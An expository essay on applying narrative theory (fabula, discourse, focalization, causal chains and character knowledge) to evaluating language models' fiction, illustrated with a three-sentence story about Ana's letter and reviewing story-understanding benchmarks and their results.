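# Narrative theory and story understanding as grounds for evaluating language models' fiction

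## What narratology studies and how it can serve evaluation

Narratology is the systematic study of the structure of narratives and of how people tell them. It began as a branch of literary theory that dealt mainly with novels and folktales, and narratologists have since applied it to film, games, news and everyday conversation. In recent years, computer scientists have used its terms to judge the stories that language models write and to test how well the models understand stories that people wrote.

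A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate how probable any sequence of words is. It writes by adding one probable word at a time, based on the words before it.

A language model's fiction is hard to score because a good story doesn't have to match any reference text, whereas a sum has one answer and a translation can be compared with a good human one. *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a sample task that opens with a woman called Rita seeing a wounded bird. In the sample answer, she rushes it to a wildlife center. A version in which she walks on and lies awake that night would share hardly a word with that answer, but it could easily be the better story. The usual training objective doesn't help either, because it rewards a model for giving high probability to the exact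 words that followed in some existing text. Researchers have been building scores that don't need a reference since at least 2020, the year of UNION, an "unreferenced metric" cited in *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026). But such a score still has to measure something, and narratology is one place to look for what to measure.

### From Aristotle to Herman

The field's central distinction goes back to Aristotle's *Poetics*, which separates everything that happens in the world a work depicts from the *muthos*, the plot as the poet narrates it. As Meister (2014) summarizes the point in *Narratology*, the plot is always a selection, arranged for aesthetic reasons. The Russian formalists, critics who tried to study literature purely as form from about 1916 to the late 1920s, called the events in order the *fabula* and their presentation the *sujet*. In the same years,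 the folklorist Vladimir Propp reduced one type of Russian fairy tale to a sequence of 31 abstract "functions", such as the hero leaving home.

French structuralists picked up both ideas in the 1960s. They hoped to find a grammar of stories, modelled on the grammar of sentences, and in 1969 one of them, Tzvetan Todorov, coined the word *narratologie* for a science that he said did not exist yet. Gérard Genette's 1972 study of Proust turned attention from what happens in a story to how it is told. Genette also separated the act of narrating from the text it produces, which expanded the original two levels to three. Seymour Chatman used the original pair in English, as "story" and "discourse", and showed in 1978 that it also applied to visual narratives. "Postclassical" narratologists later broadened the field to include readers' minds and the cultures in which stories circulate, and in 2009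 David Herman counted the occasion of telling among the basic elements of narrative.

In a recent survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) add Herman's situatedness to fabula, discourse and narration, the three levels they take from Genette, Chatman and others. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025), another recent survey, uses the same four elements but calls fabula "story".

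### Four levels in three sentences

The levels are easiest to see in something very small:

> On Monday Ana hides a letter in the clock and leaves for the coast. On Tuesday her brother Tom, who doesn't know about the letter, burns the clock. On Friday Ana returns and asks where the clock is.

The fabula is the events of a story in the order they happen in its world. Here those are the hiding, the departure, the burning, the return and the question. The fabula also includes the burning of the letter, which is never stated in the text. Readers infer it because the letter was in the clock and, as far as anyone can tell, nobody took it out. Since readers have to reconstruct the fabula, testing whether a model has grasped it partly tests the model's ability to infer.

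Discourse is the order, pace and selection with which the text presents the fabula. It is easy to overlook in Ana's story because the text tells events in the order they happen. But the text also covers five days in 38 words, skips Wednesday and Thursday, and leaves out what the letter contains and why Tom burns the clock. A writer could keep every event but begin on Friday, with Ana in the hall asking her question, and hold back the letter until the last line. This version would have quite a different effect on a reader without changing the fabula.

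The voice in these sentences belongs to nobody in the story. It addresses no one in particular, and it has information that Tom lacks. Those are facts about narration, the act of telling: who speaks, to whom, and from what position relative to the events. Genette's word for a narrator who stands outside the story's world is "heterodiegetic". If Tom told the story to a friend years later, he would be a "homodiegetic" narrator, one who is also a character. (Who speaks is a separate matter from focalization, which concerns whose perception and knowledge filter what the reader learns. An older Tom could do the talking and still confine his listener to what he knew that Tuesday.)

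That leaves situatedness, the social occasion of a story, which includes its medium, audience and purpose. Here, the three sentences are an illustration made up to explain some terms. The same words would be a reproach if Ana spoke them at a family dinner. If Tom put them in an insurance claim, their truth would matter most. The occasion for a language model's fiction is usually someone's request, and whether the story suits that request is a question of situatedness.

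Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the levels often overlap and that most of the systems they reviewed span more than one. Researchers also draw the borders differently. Liu and colleagues count focalization as part of discourse, while Hamilton and colleagues place it under narration. Wang and colleagues use three layers (fabula, plot and discourse), in which the fabula is every event possible in a story's world and the plot is what actually happens. Under this definition, Ana's fabula also contains the Tuesday on which Tom opens the clock before burning it. Two papers that report results on "fabula" may therefore have measured different things.

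### Describing stories and ranking them

Analysis at any of the four levels describes a story without judging its quality. An analyst who reports that a story opens on Friday and then goes back to Monday has described its discourse, but not judged whether going back was a good choice.

Earlier theorists often judged narratives. According to Meister, the main question about the novel for some two centuries was whether it could live up to the ancient epic. In the nineteenth century, Friedrich Spielhagen held that an ideal narrative never reminds its readers that someone is narrating. In 1921, Percy Lubbock made Henry James's technique of tying a story to one character's point of view the standard for narrative prose in general. Käte Friedemann had already replied to Spielhagen in 1910 that a narrating voice is part of what makes something a narrative, so its presence can hardly count as a defect.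 Narratology mostly grew out of Friedemann's approach. It studies how narratives work as narratives, whether they are told well or badly.

So anyone who wants a criterion of quality has to add a premise that does not follow from the definitions. Suppose a model continues Ana's story with "On Saturday she takes the letter out of the clock." Saying that this conflicts with what happened on Tuesday only describes the story. Judging the story worse for it also requires assuming that readers of this sort of story expect its world to be consistent, and that the break serves no purpose. Nearly everyone would grant that for a realistic story, but they might not for a ghost story. The added premise is much harder to justify for some other features. For example, it is hard to see what would support the claim that chronological order is better than a flashback, or the reverse, for stories in general.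 The premise might come from readers' measured preferences, the conventions of a genre, the user's request or a critic's argument.

Narrativity is the degree to which a text has the properties of a narrative, and a high score does not mean that the text is good. Liu and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Sui and colleagues found higher narrativity in language models' fabricated answers than in factually accurate ones.

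Programmers encountered this gap long before language models existed. Around 1960 the linguist Joseph Grimes wrote a program that chose some of Propp's functions at random, put them in their proper order and filled in ready-made English or Spanish templates. The handbook entry *Story Generator Algorithms* lists Sheldon Klein's later Novel Writer as the first storytelling system on record, because Grimes's work had been forgotten. James Meehan's TALE-SPIN, a Yale doctoral project of 1976, instead simulated a small world. Its characters had goals such as finding food, made plans based on their beliefs and acted on them, while the program kept an updated list of what was true.

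TALE-SPIN could produce the fable of the fox and the crow, but it could also produce a story in which John Bear is hungry, walks to some blueberries and takes them. It had no way to rank the fable higher. In *Story generation then and now*, the narratologist Marie-Laure Ryan proposes a reason why the bear's story is dull. When a plan fails or deceives somebody, the reader compares the intended events with the actual ones, but a plan that simply works leaves nothing to compare. By that measure Ana's story is better than the bear's, since she presumably meant to come back to her letter. A ranking needs premises of this kind, and this one is plausible, but Ryan writes that there is no general theory of narrative interest, "only a gut feeling of what patterns create good ...".

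Liu and colleagues reach a similar position from computer science. They advise against pursuing a single benchmark for "narrative quality" and recommend better measures of individual attributes. That seems right, because a score for one attribute can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not people agree that the attribute is a merit.

### A yardstick for writers and questions for readers

Evaluators can use the theory in two different ways. They can judge a text that a model wrote against it, as with the sentence about Saturday, or they can give the model a story and use the theory to write questions about that story. Ana's story raises questions at every level. What happened to the letter? Which days does the text skip? Is the narrator one of the characters? Why might someone tell this story? Hamilton and colleagues list fifty such aspects of narrative and write a question for each. Some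 of the questions have a single right answer, while others, such as why Tom burned the clock, are perspectival, meaning that competent readers may rightly differ.

Once someone has written the answer key for a reading test, the same questions can be used to test every model. A story that a model has just written has no key, so someone has to read it closely enough to know what happens and who knows what, then do the same for the next story. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues, who reviewed 68 papers, found that theory has shaped work on understanding stories more than work on generating them.

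Most of the reading tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A hundred variations on Ana's story, each with one question and one correct answer, would make a small benchmark, scored by the share of correct answers. Hamilton and colleagues also require that the data and code be openly available and that the test run on any model. They point out that a benchmark is never neutral, because somebody has to choose the stories, the criteria and what counts as "understanding". In making these choices, researchers also rely on the further premise, usually without stating it.

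Free-form writing often has no list of correct answers, and paying people to read thousands of passages is slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, a language model that scores or checks a text. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses judges prompted to act as a literary analyst and expert in narratology. They rate each passage from 1 to 5 on three defined criteria. The first, agency, is whether the passage keeps to one protagonist or two main characters throughout the action. A passage that jumps from one figure to the next should get a low rating, even if each of them does something. Three models scored about 13,000 passages from the NarraDetect collection. Two others rated text generated by language models, some of which had components deliberately disabled.

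All five judges agreed closely with human ratings of NarraDetect passages. This is good evidence that they can identify narrative features in a passage much as people do, at least in the kind of text that people rated, but much weaker evidence that they could rank short stories by merit. Ranking stories this way would require defending the claim that more agency, in this sense, makes a story better, and many admired novels with large casts and shifting focus count against it.

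## The order of events and what causes what

Narratologists measure time more exactly than any other part of a story. Genette compared the order, duration and frequency of events in fabula and discourse.

*Order* is the relation between the sequence in which events happen and the sequence in which the text presents them. In a flashback, the text returns to an earlier event, as when Ana's story opens on Friday and then goes back to Monday. In a flash-forward, it jumps ahead, as in "On Monday Ana hides a letter that she will never read again." Either technique can create or destroy suspense.

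*Duration* compares how long something takes in the story world with how much text it gets. A novelist could give four pages to the minute in which the clock catches fire and one line to the rest of the week. *Frequency* compares how often something happens with how often the text presents it. "Ana hid her letters in the clock every winter" describes many events in one sentence. If Ana, Tom and a neighbour each describe the fire, the text presents one event three times. A careless reader might mistake this for three fires and see a plot error, since the clock can only burn once.

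### Causes in Ana's story

None of these comparisons involves cause. E. M. Forster illustrated the difference between sequence and cause in 1927 with two examples. "The king died and then the queen died" gives two events in order. "The king died, and then the queen died of grief" makes the first death the cause of the second, and Forster called only this version a plot. But many readers will suspect grief from the first version alone.

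To study such connections, psychologists needed a test they could apply to any two events in a story. Tom Trabasso, Paul van den Broek and their colleagues used one called "necessity in the circumstances". As Fletcher and Bloom (1988) explain it in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, A causes B if, in the circumstances the text describes, B would not have occurred without A. Causes in this broad sense include motives, emotional reactions and mere enabling conditions as well as physical causes. Drawing an arrow for every pair of events that passes the test produces a causal network.

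Here are the arrows for Ana's story:

| Earlier event or state | Later event | What if the earlier one had been missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana hides the letter in the clock | The letter burns | The letter would have been somewhere else |
| Tom burns the clock | The letter burns | The letter would have survived |
| Ana leaves | Ana returns | She would have had nowhere to return from |
| Ana returns | Ana asks about the clock | She would still have been at the coast |
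| Tom burns the clock | Ana asks about the clock | She would have seen the clock in its place |
| Ana hides the letter in the clock | Ana asks about the clock | Probably no question, though people do ask about missing clocks |
| Ana leaves | Tom burns the clock | Unclear: she might have stopped him |
| Tom doesn't know about the letter | Tom burns the clock | Unclear: he might have burned it anyway |

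The main causal chain is the path of arrows from the opening of a story to its final outcome. In Ana's story, it certainly includes her departure, her return and her question. The hiding also belongs in the chain if she asks because she wants her letter. The burning of the clock belongs only if her absence made it possible, because nothing else in the text could have caused it.

The burning of the letter isn't on the chain under any reading. It has causes but no consequences, since Ana would ask the same question if the letter had survived. Yet most readers would probably say the lost letter is the point of the story, and an editor who kept only the events on the main chain would cut it. If the story ran one sentence longer and Tom's answer made Ana cry over her letter, the burning would be on the chain. So an event with no consequences may be padding, or the story may have ended before the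 consequences occurred.

Another weakness of the test is that it relies on someone imagining the story without an event, and the text often doesn't show what would have happened. The test also gives the wrong result when there is a backup cause. If a neighbour would have burned the clock on Wednesday had Tom not done it, the letter would have burned anyway, so Tom's fire fails the test even though it plainly destroyed the letter.

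Still, the networks do predict what readers remember. Trabasso and van den Broek found in 1985 that people remember an event better if it has more causal connections or lies on the main chain. Fletcher and Bloom found both effects again when 48 students read short texts and wrote down what they remembered. In one of the texts, a farmer drops a stone on his cat's tail so that the cat will scratch the dog, whose barking will frighten a donkey into the barn. Fletcher and Bloom also proposed that readers hold in short-term memory whatever is most likely to have caused the next thing they read. Measures based on this idea explained 31% of the variation in recall. That is respectable for a theory of memory, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and readers can remember an event well without it being a good one.

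Readers keep track of time, place, people and intentions as well as causes. In the event-indexing model, which Rolf Zwaan and colleagues proposed in 1995, readers check whether each new event continues the current situation in these five respects, and they update their picture of it where it doesn't. When Ana's story moves from Monday to Tuesday, the person acting and his intentions also change, and the text gives no cause for the fire, so little besides the clock and the letter connects the two sentences.

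The model is useful for dividing up long books. Ou and Lapata (2026), in *Storyline Trees*, had a language model cut novels into scenes wherever the time, place or narrative focus changed. Language models then answered questions about the novels better when they retrieved whole scenes than when they retrieved chapters or generic chunks of text.

### Flashback or contradiction?

Suppose Ana's story continues after Friday with one of these sentences:

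- She had copied the letter out on Sunday night.
- She had taken the letter out of the clock on Thursday.
- Ana folds the letter and opens the back of the clock.

All three could be flashbacks. The copying clearly is one, because "had" places it before Friday and nothing else in the story rules out Sunday. The Thursday sentence has the same grammar, but by Thursday the clock is ash and Ana is at the coast. The folding has no time marker. It is impossible as the next event on Friday, but it fits as a return to Monday. Readers will probably take it that way if a line break or a change of scene signals a flashback. Otherwise they may conclude that the writer forgot the fire.

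A flashback changes an event's place in the discourse, but the events still fit a possible timeline. If the text contains a contradiction in time, no timeline fits everything stated or implied in it.

A checker needs rules for ordering events before it can find timeline errors in a machine-written story without flagging every flashback. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) contains a good set, written for labelling pairs of events. Causes come before effects. An event also comes before the act of remembering or reporting it, even if the verb of remembering appears first, so in "Ana recalls hiding the letter" the hiding is earlier. The labeller may also answer that the order is too hard to tell. A checker needs that option because it would otherwise have to guess at every vague passage, and a wrong guess can produce a contradiction that isn't in the story.

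It also has to detect where a flashback begins and ends. *KnowMe-Bench* (2026) reorders first-person life stories with a program that tracks flashbacks using a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. The program adds an item when a flashback begins and removes it when the flashback ends, so it can handle a memory inside another memory. It moves the remembered event back to its own date but leaves whatever prompted the memory in the present.

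Even with a perfect timeline, a checker that looked only at when events happen would miss the error in the Thursday sentence, because a letter can be removed on Thursday after a fire on Tuesday. The error is that the letter is taken out of a clock that Tuesday's fire destroyed. The checker therefore needs causal knowledge (what each event makes possible or impossible) to detect what looks like an error about time.

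*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) offers a way to test this, using news articles. It starts from a dated record of events and generates true articles in chronological order, true articles with flashbacks, and fake articles that keep the same events but falsify their chronology. A detector has to reject the fakes but accept the true articles with flashbacks. The design would need one change for fiction. Because a story has no outside record to contradict, the altered versions would have to contradict something the story itself establishes. For example, moving Ana's departure to Sunday would make a news report false, but it would only make a story slightly different.

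### Testing whether models follow cause

The Story Cloze Test is an early and influential attempt to measure causal understanding. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) gave programs the first four sentences of a story and had them choose between two endings in each of 3,742 cases. The stories are deliberately realistic. The instructions to the crowd workers who wrote them listed a basketball match between Bill and Sam as acceptable and the same match between a puppy and a kitten as unacceptable. The test therefore covers what usually follows from what in everyday life.

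People got every case right. Guessing would get about 50%, and published programs took about a year to get past 60%. Then Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, reached 72.4% with a simple classifier that was not given the four opening sentences. It used only the length of each ending and short sequences of words and characters. Cai and colleagues independently got 72.5% from the endings alone.

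This worked because people write differently when asked for a wrong ending. Their wrong endings were slightly shorter and used more negative words, such as "hates". Mostafazadeh and colleagues had the same person write both endings for each story, which controls for differences between writers but not for differences between the two tasks.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried a language model that did use the story. Choosing the ending with the higher probability given the story, p(ending | story), was right only 55% of the time. Dividing by the probability of the ending on its own, p(ending | story) / p(ending), raised this to 67.7%, because the division discounts endings that are probable only because they use common words. Adding these probabilities to the style classifier gave 75.2%, then the best result on the test. Most of that score could be reached without the story, so anyone who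 builds a multiple-choice test of narrative should also run it with the narrative removed.

Subtler causal cues come from grammar. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 16 stories, each in two versions. In one story, Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes, Alisha then arranged some flowers, and several sentences later there was a loud noise. Earlier experiments had shown that people are more likely to think the dishes caused the noise if Rob "was washing" them, since he might still be doing so. The study varied the wording of every prompt in 30 ways.

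When the action was complete ("Lena ran down the stairs"), models recognized that Lena was downstairs 88% of the time, the same as people. When it was unfinished ("Lena was running down the stairs"), models accepted that she was not downstairs only 18% of the time, compared with 71% for people. This gap may be partly due to the question, which doesn't specify a moment, since someone running down the stairs will presumably reach the bottom before the story ends.

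The causal question is better evidence. Like people, the models named the dishes more often when the washing was unfinished. Most did so less often than people, though larger models came closer to the human rate. When Rob had finished washing, about a third of people still blamed the dishes, but the models hardly ever did. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The stories are still a useful test because changing a single verb form changes which cause readers infer, and fiction writers often use such cues.

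In *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding*, Sun, Chao and Li (2023) tested whether a model can identify causes in a story and whether those causes help it judge the story. They gave ChatGPT a numbered list of a story's sentences, with six worked examples, and asked it to identify the causal links. It agreed with human labels on 74% of event pairs from everyday stories, compared with 70% for a specially trained system.

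They then had ChatGPT rate 2,000 stories by older story generators, with and without a causal graph it had made of each story in the prompt, and compared its ratings with people's. For five-sentence stories, with no sample stories in the rating prompt, the graph raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.53 to 0.58. Adding the word "causal" to the prompt had almost no effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the causes themselves helped or whether ChatGPT rated better because it had first gone through the story event by event.

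On longer stories, which averaged 20 sentences, the graph raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.33. But a cruder score, which measured how predictable the text was to the old model GPT-2, reached 0.37. Sun and colleagues point out that these stories contain more dialogue and vaguer events, which makes the graphs less reliable. Most published fiction also has these features. The result gives some support to the premise that readers value causal connection, mainly in very short stories that contain little else.

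### Testing whether models follow order

People can often work out the order of a story's events from what causes what. Mostafazadeh and colleagues shuffled the sentences of 50 particularly good everyday stories and had five workers put each story back in order. The majority order was correct for all 50, even though the stories rarely contained words like "first" or "then". For 50 stories picked at random, it was correct for 86%.

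A model may not need to track causes to tell which part of a story came earlier. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) used pairs of 50-word passages from Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They asked 97 people who had recently read the book, and two Llama 3.1 models that had the whole novel in their prompt, which passage came earlier in the text. People and models were both close to guessing when the two passages were near each other, and the models got at least 70% right when the passages were far apart. When the researchers cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them, which wrecked the plot, the models still did about as well.

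The models evidently used a record of where each passage appeared in the text. This finding was useful to Pink and colleagues, who were studying memory. As a test of narrative, however, the task measures position in the discourse, and a model could pass it without representing when anything happened in the fabula.

A test of the fabula has to be about when events happened, regardless of where they appear in the text. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 fictional passages, mostly personal stories set in Bangladesh. Five inexpensive models had to fill in a grid with the relation between every pair of events in a passage, using the 13 relations that James Allen defined in 1983 for two stretches of time. One stretch can come before another, meet it, overlap it, start it, finish it or fall during it. Each of these six relations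 has a converse, and the thirteenth is that the two stretches coincide. For example, Tom's fire falls during Ana's absence.

The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got only 45% of pairs right, while always answering "before" would have got 61%. Most of the shortfall came from formatting. Under the strict scoring rule, a row with one symbol too many or too few lost all its answers, so the score depended on counting symbols as well as understanding the story. Such rows were common in large grids. When the researchers recovered the answers they could still place, the model matched the score for always answering "before". On the pairs it had answered in the proper format, it was right 75% of the time.

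Flashbacks were harder, and formatting doesn't explain why. Both the order of the text and the order of the event list in the prompt could mislead the model. When at most one of them contradicted the true chronology, DeepSeek was right on more than 90% of the before-and-after pairs it answered. When both did, as in a typical flashback, its accuracy fell to 74%. GPT-6-Luna, the second-best model, had a similar drop. Flashbacks in video may be harder still. In *NEST* (2026), a test on long videos, five of seven models scored zero on relations involving flashbacks.

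The grids also show that a checker can be consistent without being accurate. DeepSeek's answers almost never contradicted each other. If it put A before B, it also put B after A in all but 0.3% of pairs. But it was wrong on a quarter of the pairs it answered. A checker like this could build a consistent but wrong timeline, then miss real errors in the story or report ones that aren't there. The researchers' own answer key also had errors, with impossible timelines for 32 of the 360 passages. They haven't yet measured how well human annotators agree, so we don't know what a good human score would be.

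Most other tests in this area don't concern fiction. In their survey, Hamilton and colleagues matched four available benchmarks to the narrative aspect of order (TRaVelER, ToT, MAVEN-ERE and TRAM), all of which test reasoning about time or relations between events more generally. A model that does badly on them will probably struggle with a novel's timeline, but a model may do well without ever having to work out that a scene is a memory. They matched no benchmark to duration. Frequency isn't among the survey's fifty aspects of narrative, and none of these tests is designed to catch a model that mistakes three accounts of one fire for three fires.

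## What each character knows, and who tells the story

A story can have a sound timeline and still go wrong because a character knows something she had no way to learn. Suppose Tom burns Ana's letter on Tuesday, while she is away at the coast for the week. When she comes home on Friday, she says, "You burned my letter," before Tom has spoken. Her accusation is true and comes after the fire, but nobody has told her what Tom did.

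The mistake is easy to miss because readers do know about the fire. To catch it, a checker has to separate what the narrator has told the reader from what each character could have learned. Narratologists study the narrator's side of this under the name "focalization".

### Who sees and who speaks

Genette coined the word in 1972 for the way a narrative selects or restricts information, relative to what the narrator and the characters know. He distinguished three kinds and, as Niederhoff's handbook entry *Focalization* (2011) explains, borrowed a formula for each from Todorov. Here they are with three versions of Ana's return:

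| Kind | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Narrator > Character: the narrator says more than any character knows | Ana looked for the clock. Tom had burned it on Tuesday, with her letter inside. |
| Internal | Narrator = Character: the narrator says only what a given character knows | The shelf was empty. Tom must have moved the clock, Ana thought, and the letter with it. |
| External | Narrator < Character: the narrator says less than the character knows | Ana stopped in front of the shelf. "Where's the clock?" she said. |

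The original three sentences about Ana have zero focalization, since no character knows about both the hiding and the fire.

Genette distinguished "who sees?" from "who speaks?", but it isn't always clear who sees. At the start of Dickens's *Great Expectations*, the adult Pip recalls visiting his family's graves as a small boy and imagining his relatives from the shape of their tombstones. The passage gives the boy's thoughts in the adult's elaborate, ironic language. Niederhoff argues that it makes little sense to ask which of the two is the focalizer, the one who sees, because the passage wavers between them.

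The formulas also measure something narrower than point of view. A novel might open with a woman's name, her husband's name and how long she has lived in the town. She knows all of this, so the passage satisfies "Narrator = Character", but it doesn't present the town through her eyes.

Mieke Bal's influential revision moved focalization towards point of view. She separated the perceiver (the "focalizer", who may be a character or someone outside the story) from what is perceived, which may be visible, like an action, or invisible, like a thought. This merges Genette's zero and external kinds, because the characters are seen from outside in both. Niederhoff objects that the two differ greatly in knowledge, since the narrator can report anyone's thoughts with zero focalization and no one's with external focalization. Genette's version is more useful for checking who knows what, while Bal's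 may suit a judge who wants to know whether a scene feels as if a character is living through it.

Genette also named two kinds of breach in focalization. A *paralepsis* gives the reader information that the focalization should exclude, as when a story that otherwise stays with Ana at the coast mentions that her clock is on fire. A *paralipsis* omits information that the focalization should include. For example, the narrator might report Ana's every thought as she hides the letter except what the letter says, which may keep people reading. Neither breach is a continuity error, because the events don't contradict each other. He also thought that each text sets its own norm, so a checker would have to work out a story's pattern before it could identify a breach.

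Even labelling focalization is hard. *Says Who?* (Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained annotators often disagree about it in short literary excerpts. GPT-4o did about as well as they did, with an average F1 of 84.79%. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds.) *FocalLens* (2026) tested ten models on 300 paragraphs from four works, including *Ulysses* and *Persuasion*, and GPT-5.6 did best, with an F1 of 83.1%. These scores suggest that a model could describe a story's focalization reasonably well, at least in published fiction. They come from different texts and labelling schemes, so they don't show whether models have improved.

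### A record for each character

A knowledge state is what a given character can plausibly know at a given point in the fabula. One way to keep track is to give each character a separate record and change it only when something reaches that character: they see or hear it, somebody tells them, or they infer it. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes a memory system for long fiction that works this way and also stores how the character found out. For Ana's story, the records would look like this:

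| Time | What is true | Ana's record | Tom's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The letter is in the clock | The letter is in the clock (she put it there) | Nothing about a letter |
| Tuesday | The clock and the letter have burned | The letter is in the clock | The clock has burned (he burned it) |
| Friday | The clock and the letter have burned | The clock is missing (she sees this) | Ana wants the clock (she asks for it) |

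Ana's belief about the letter is false from Tuesday on, but a good record of her beliefs still includes it. Her accusation depends on there having been a fire and on Tom having lit it, and neither fact is in her record. One more sentence could repair the story. If she found the clock's hands in the fireplace, and only Tom had been at home, she could infer the rest.

The records are harder to use than to draw up, because characters don't always say what they know. Ana might only suspect the truth and make the accusation to watch Tom's face, and the author might not reveal the bluff for another ten pages. Tom might pretend not to understand and answer, "What clock?" A checker that treated every line of dialogue as sincere would be wrong about what both characters know.

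Dramatic irony is the opposite of Ana's mistake. If she tells Tom that she is looking forward to reading her letter after dinner, the scene works only because she doesn't know about the fire and every reader does.

Magic can also explain how a character knows something. If the story has established that Ana can see the past by touching a shelf, the accusation makes sense. A checker should not invent such powers to excuse a mistake.

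### Two tests of whether models keep track

Earlier tests mostly use direct questions about beliefs. FANToM (Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which one speaker leaves and returns, having missed part of what the others said. CharToM-QA (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has questions about characters in classic novels. GPT-5.4 got 65% of those right, against 25% for guessing, but the novels may well have been in its training data. The passages are also more than 2,000 words long, so a wrong answer might be due to their length.

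*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models take into account what a character knows when nobody mentions it. The title refers to a theory that humans differ from other apes in how they understand what others know and intend, but the study did not test chimpanzees.

In the next-action task, a model reads a very short story and chooses what a character will do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog in a park. Deeper in the brush, the dog stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious, and it doesn't come back when Mark calls. The model must choose whether Mark will look for the dog or call 911. Mark hasn't seen the injured person, so the model should choose that he will look for the dog.

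To build the task, Yang and colleagues collected 500 stories in five genres from two short-fiction websites and had a model summarize them. GPT-5 then searched each summary for a fact that a character couldn't know but that would change what the character did if they knew it. If there was none, GPT-5 invented one and added it to the summary. It also wrote the two answers. The final stories averaged 93 words.

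In the detection task, which is closer to an editor's job, a model had to say whether each story contained a logical error and, if so, quote it. To create the errors, GPT-5 rewrote one event in each summary so that a character mentioned or acted on the forbidden fact, and changed as little else as possible. This gave 500 altered stories to go with the 500 correct ones, averaging about 600 words. The design resembles that of FlawedFictions, a broader test of plot holes.

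In one altered story, a girl called Beatrice does chores for an old woman and privately thinks of them as "secret witch training with the mysterious woman". When the Duke comes looking for her, he blurts out that exact phrase. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus all judged the story consistent.

Human annotators checked the material for both tasks and revised about 40% of it. They rejected altered stories in which magic or a lie could explain the knowledge, and they deleted giveaways such as "not knowing the injured person in the brush".

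These are the main results. The two middle columns show how often each reader reported an error in the altered and the correct stories.

| Reader | Next action: accuracy | Altered stories flagged | Correct stories flagged | Detection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 70% | 18% | 0.76 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.69 | 48% | 12% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 | 86% | 72% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 27% | 7% | 0.60 |
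| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 10% | 8% | 0.51 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro have opposite biases. GPT-4o accepted almost every story, so it was right about most of the correct ones but missed nine out of ten errors. Gemini caught more errors than people did, but it also objected to most of the correct stories, so an editor would soon start ignoring it. The most important measure is the difference between the two middle columns, which is 52 points for people, 36 for Claude, 14 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-4o.

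But some of Gemini's objections may have been fair. In one of the correct stories, a man marries and "did not see or speak to Ellie again", but thirty years later he has dinner with her. Gemini and GPT-5 both flagged this. Yang and colleagues count it as a false alarm because they read the sentence as covering only the years of his marriage. I suspect many editors would have queried it too.

The prompt covered any logical error, and the stories were machine-generated summaries, so a few of the "correct" ones probably contain other flaws.

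The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions for each task. The gap between them and the best model on next actions is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the gap on detection could be. With 50 questions, the human score of 0.76 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.63 to 0.86, and Claude's 0.68 falls inside that range. Two people are also too few to show how much readers differ.

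The newest models in Yang and colleagues' study are GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which the study doesn't cover.

### Can't they do it, or don't they think of it?

Yang and colleagues also ran both tasks with an added instruction to focus on what the characters know. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 points on next actions and 12.6 points on detection. The best next-action score was 0.85, still below what people scored without the instruction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge.

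The gains, though, suggest that the models had at least part of the ability and weren't using it, because the instruction doesn't reveal who knows what and they still had to work that out from the story. The instruction closed 16 of the 23 points between the best model and people, and the remaining 7 may reflect a real lack of ability. Extra reasoning time hardly helped. GPT-5 scored 0.57 on next actions at its low setting and 0.58 at its high one, which makes sense if the models spend the extra time on something other than what each character knows.

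In a further experiment that supports this, Yang and colleagues measured how much the words a model quoted as the error overlapped with the actual error, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 on the altered stories. Highlighting the faulty event raised its score to 0.22, and also highlighting the event that contained the forbidden fact raised it to 0.30. Telling the model to consider the character's knowledge as well doubled the score to 0.61. People scored 0.86 with both events highlighted and no such hint. But these scores cover only altered stories, so a model that had become more likely to report errors in any story would also have improved.

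Another possible explanation for the next-action results is that the models were predicting the plot. A writer who puts a bleeding stranger in the brush usually wants somebody to find them. A model trained on many stories might choose the 911 call because the story seems to be heading there, regardless of what Mark knows. Yang and colleagues checked whether the answer options were misleading the models by having them write their own answers, and scores changed little. This doesn't rule out plot prediction, because the models were still asked what happens next. Rewriting the stories as witness statements could test this explanation, because it would weaken expectations about plot without changing what each character knows.

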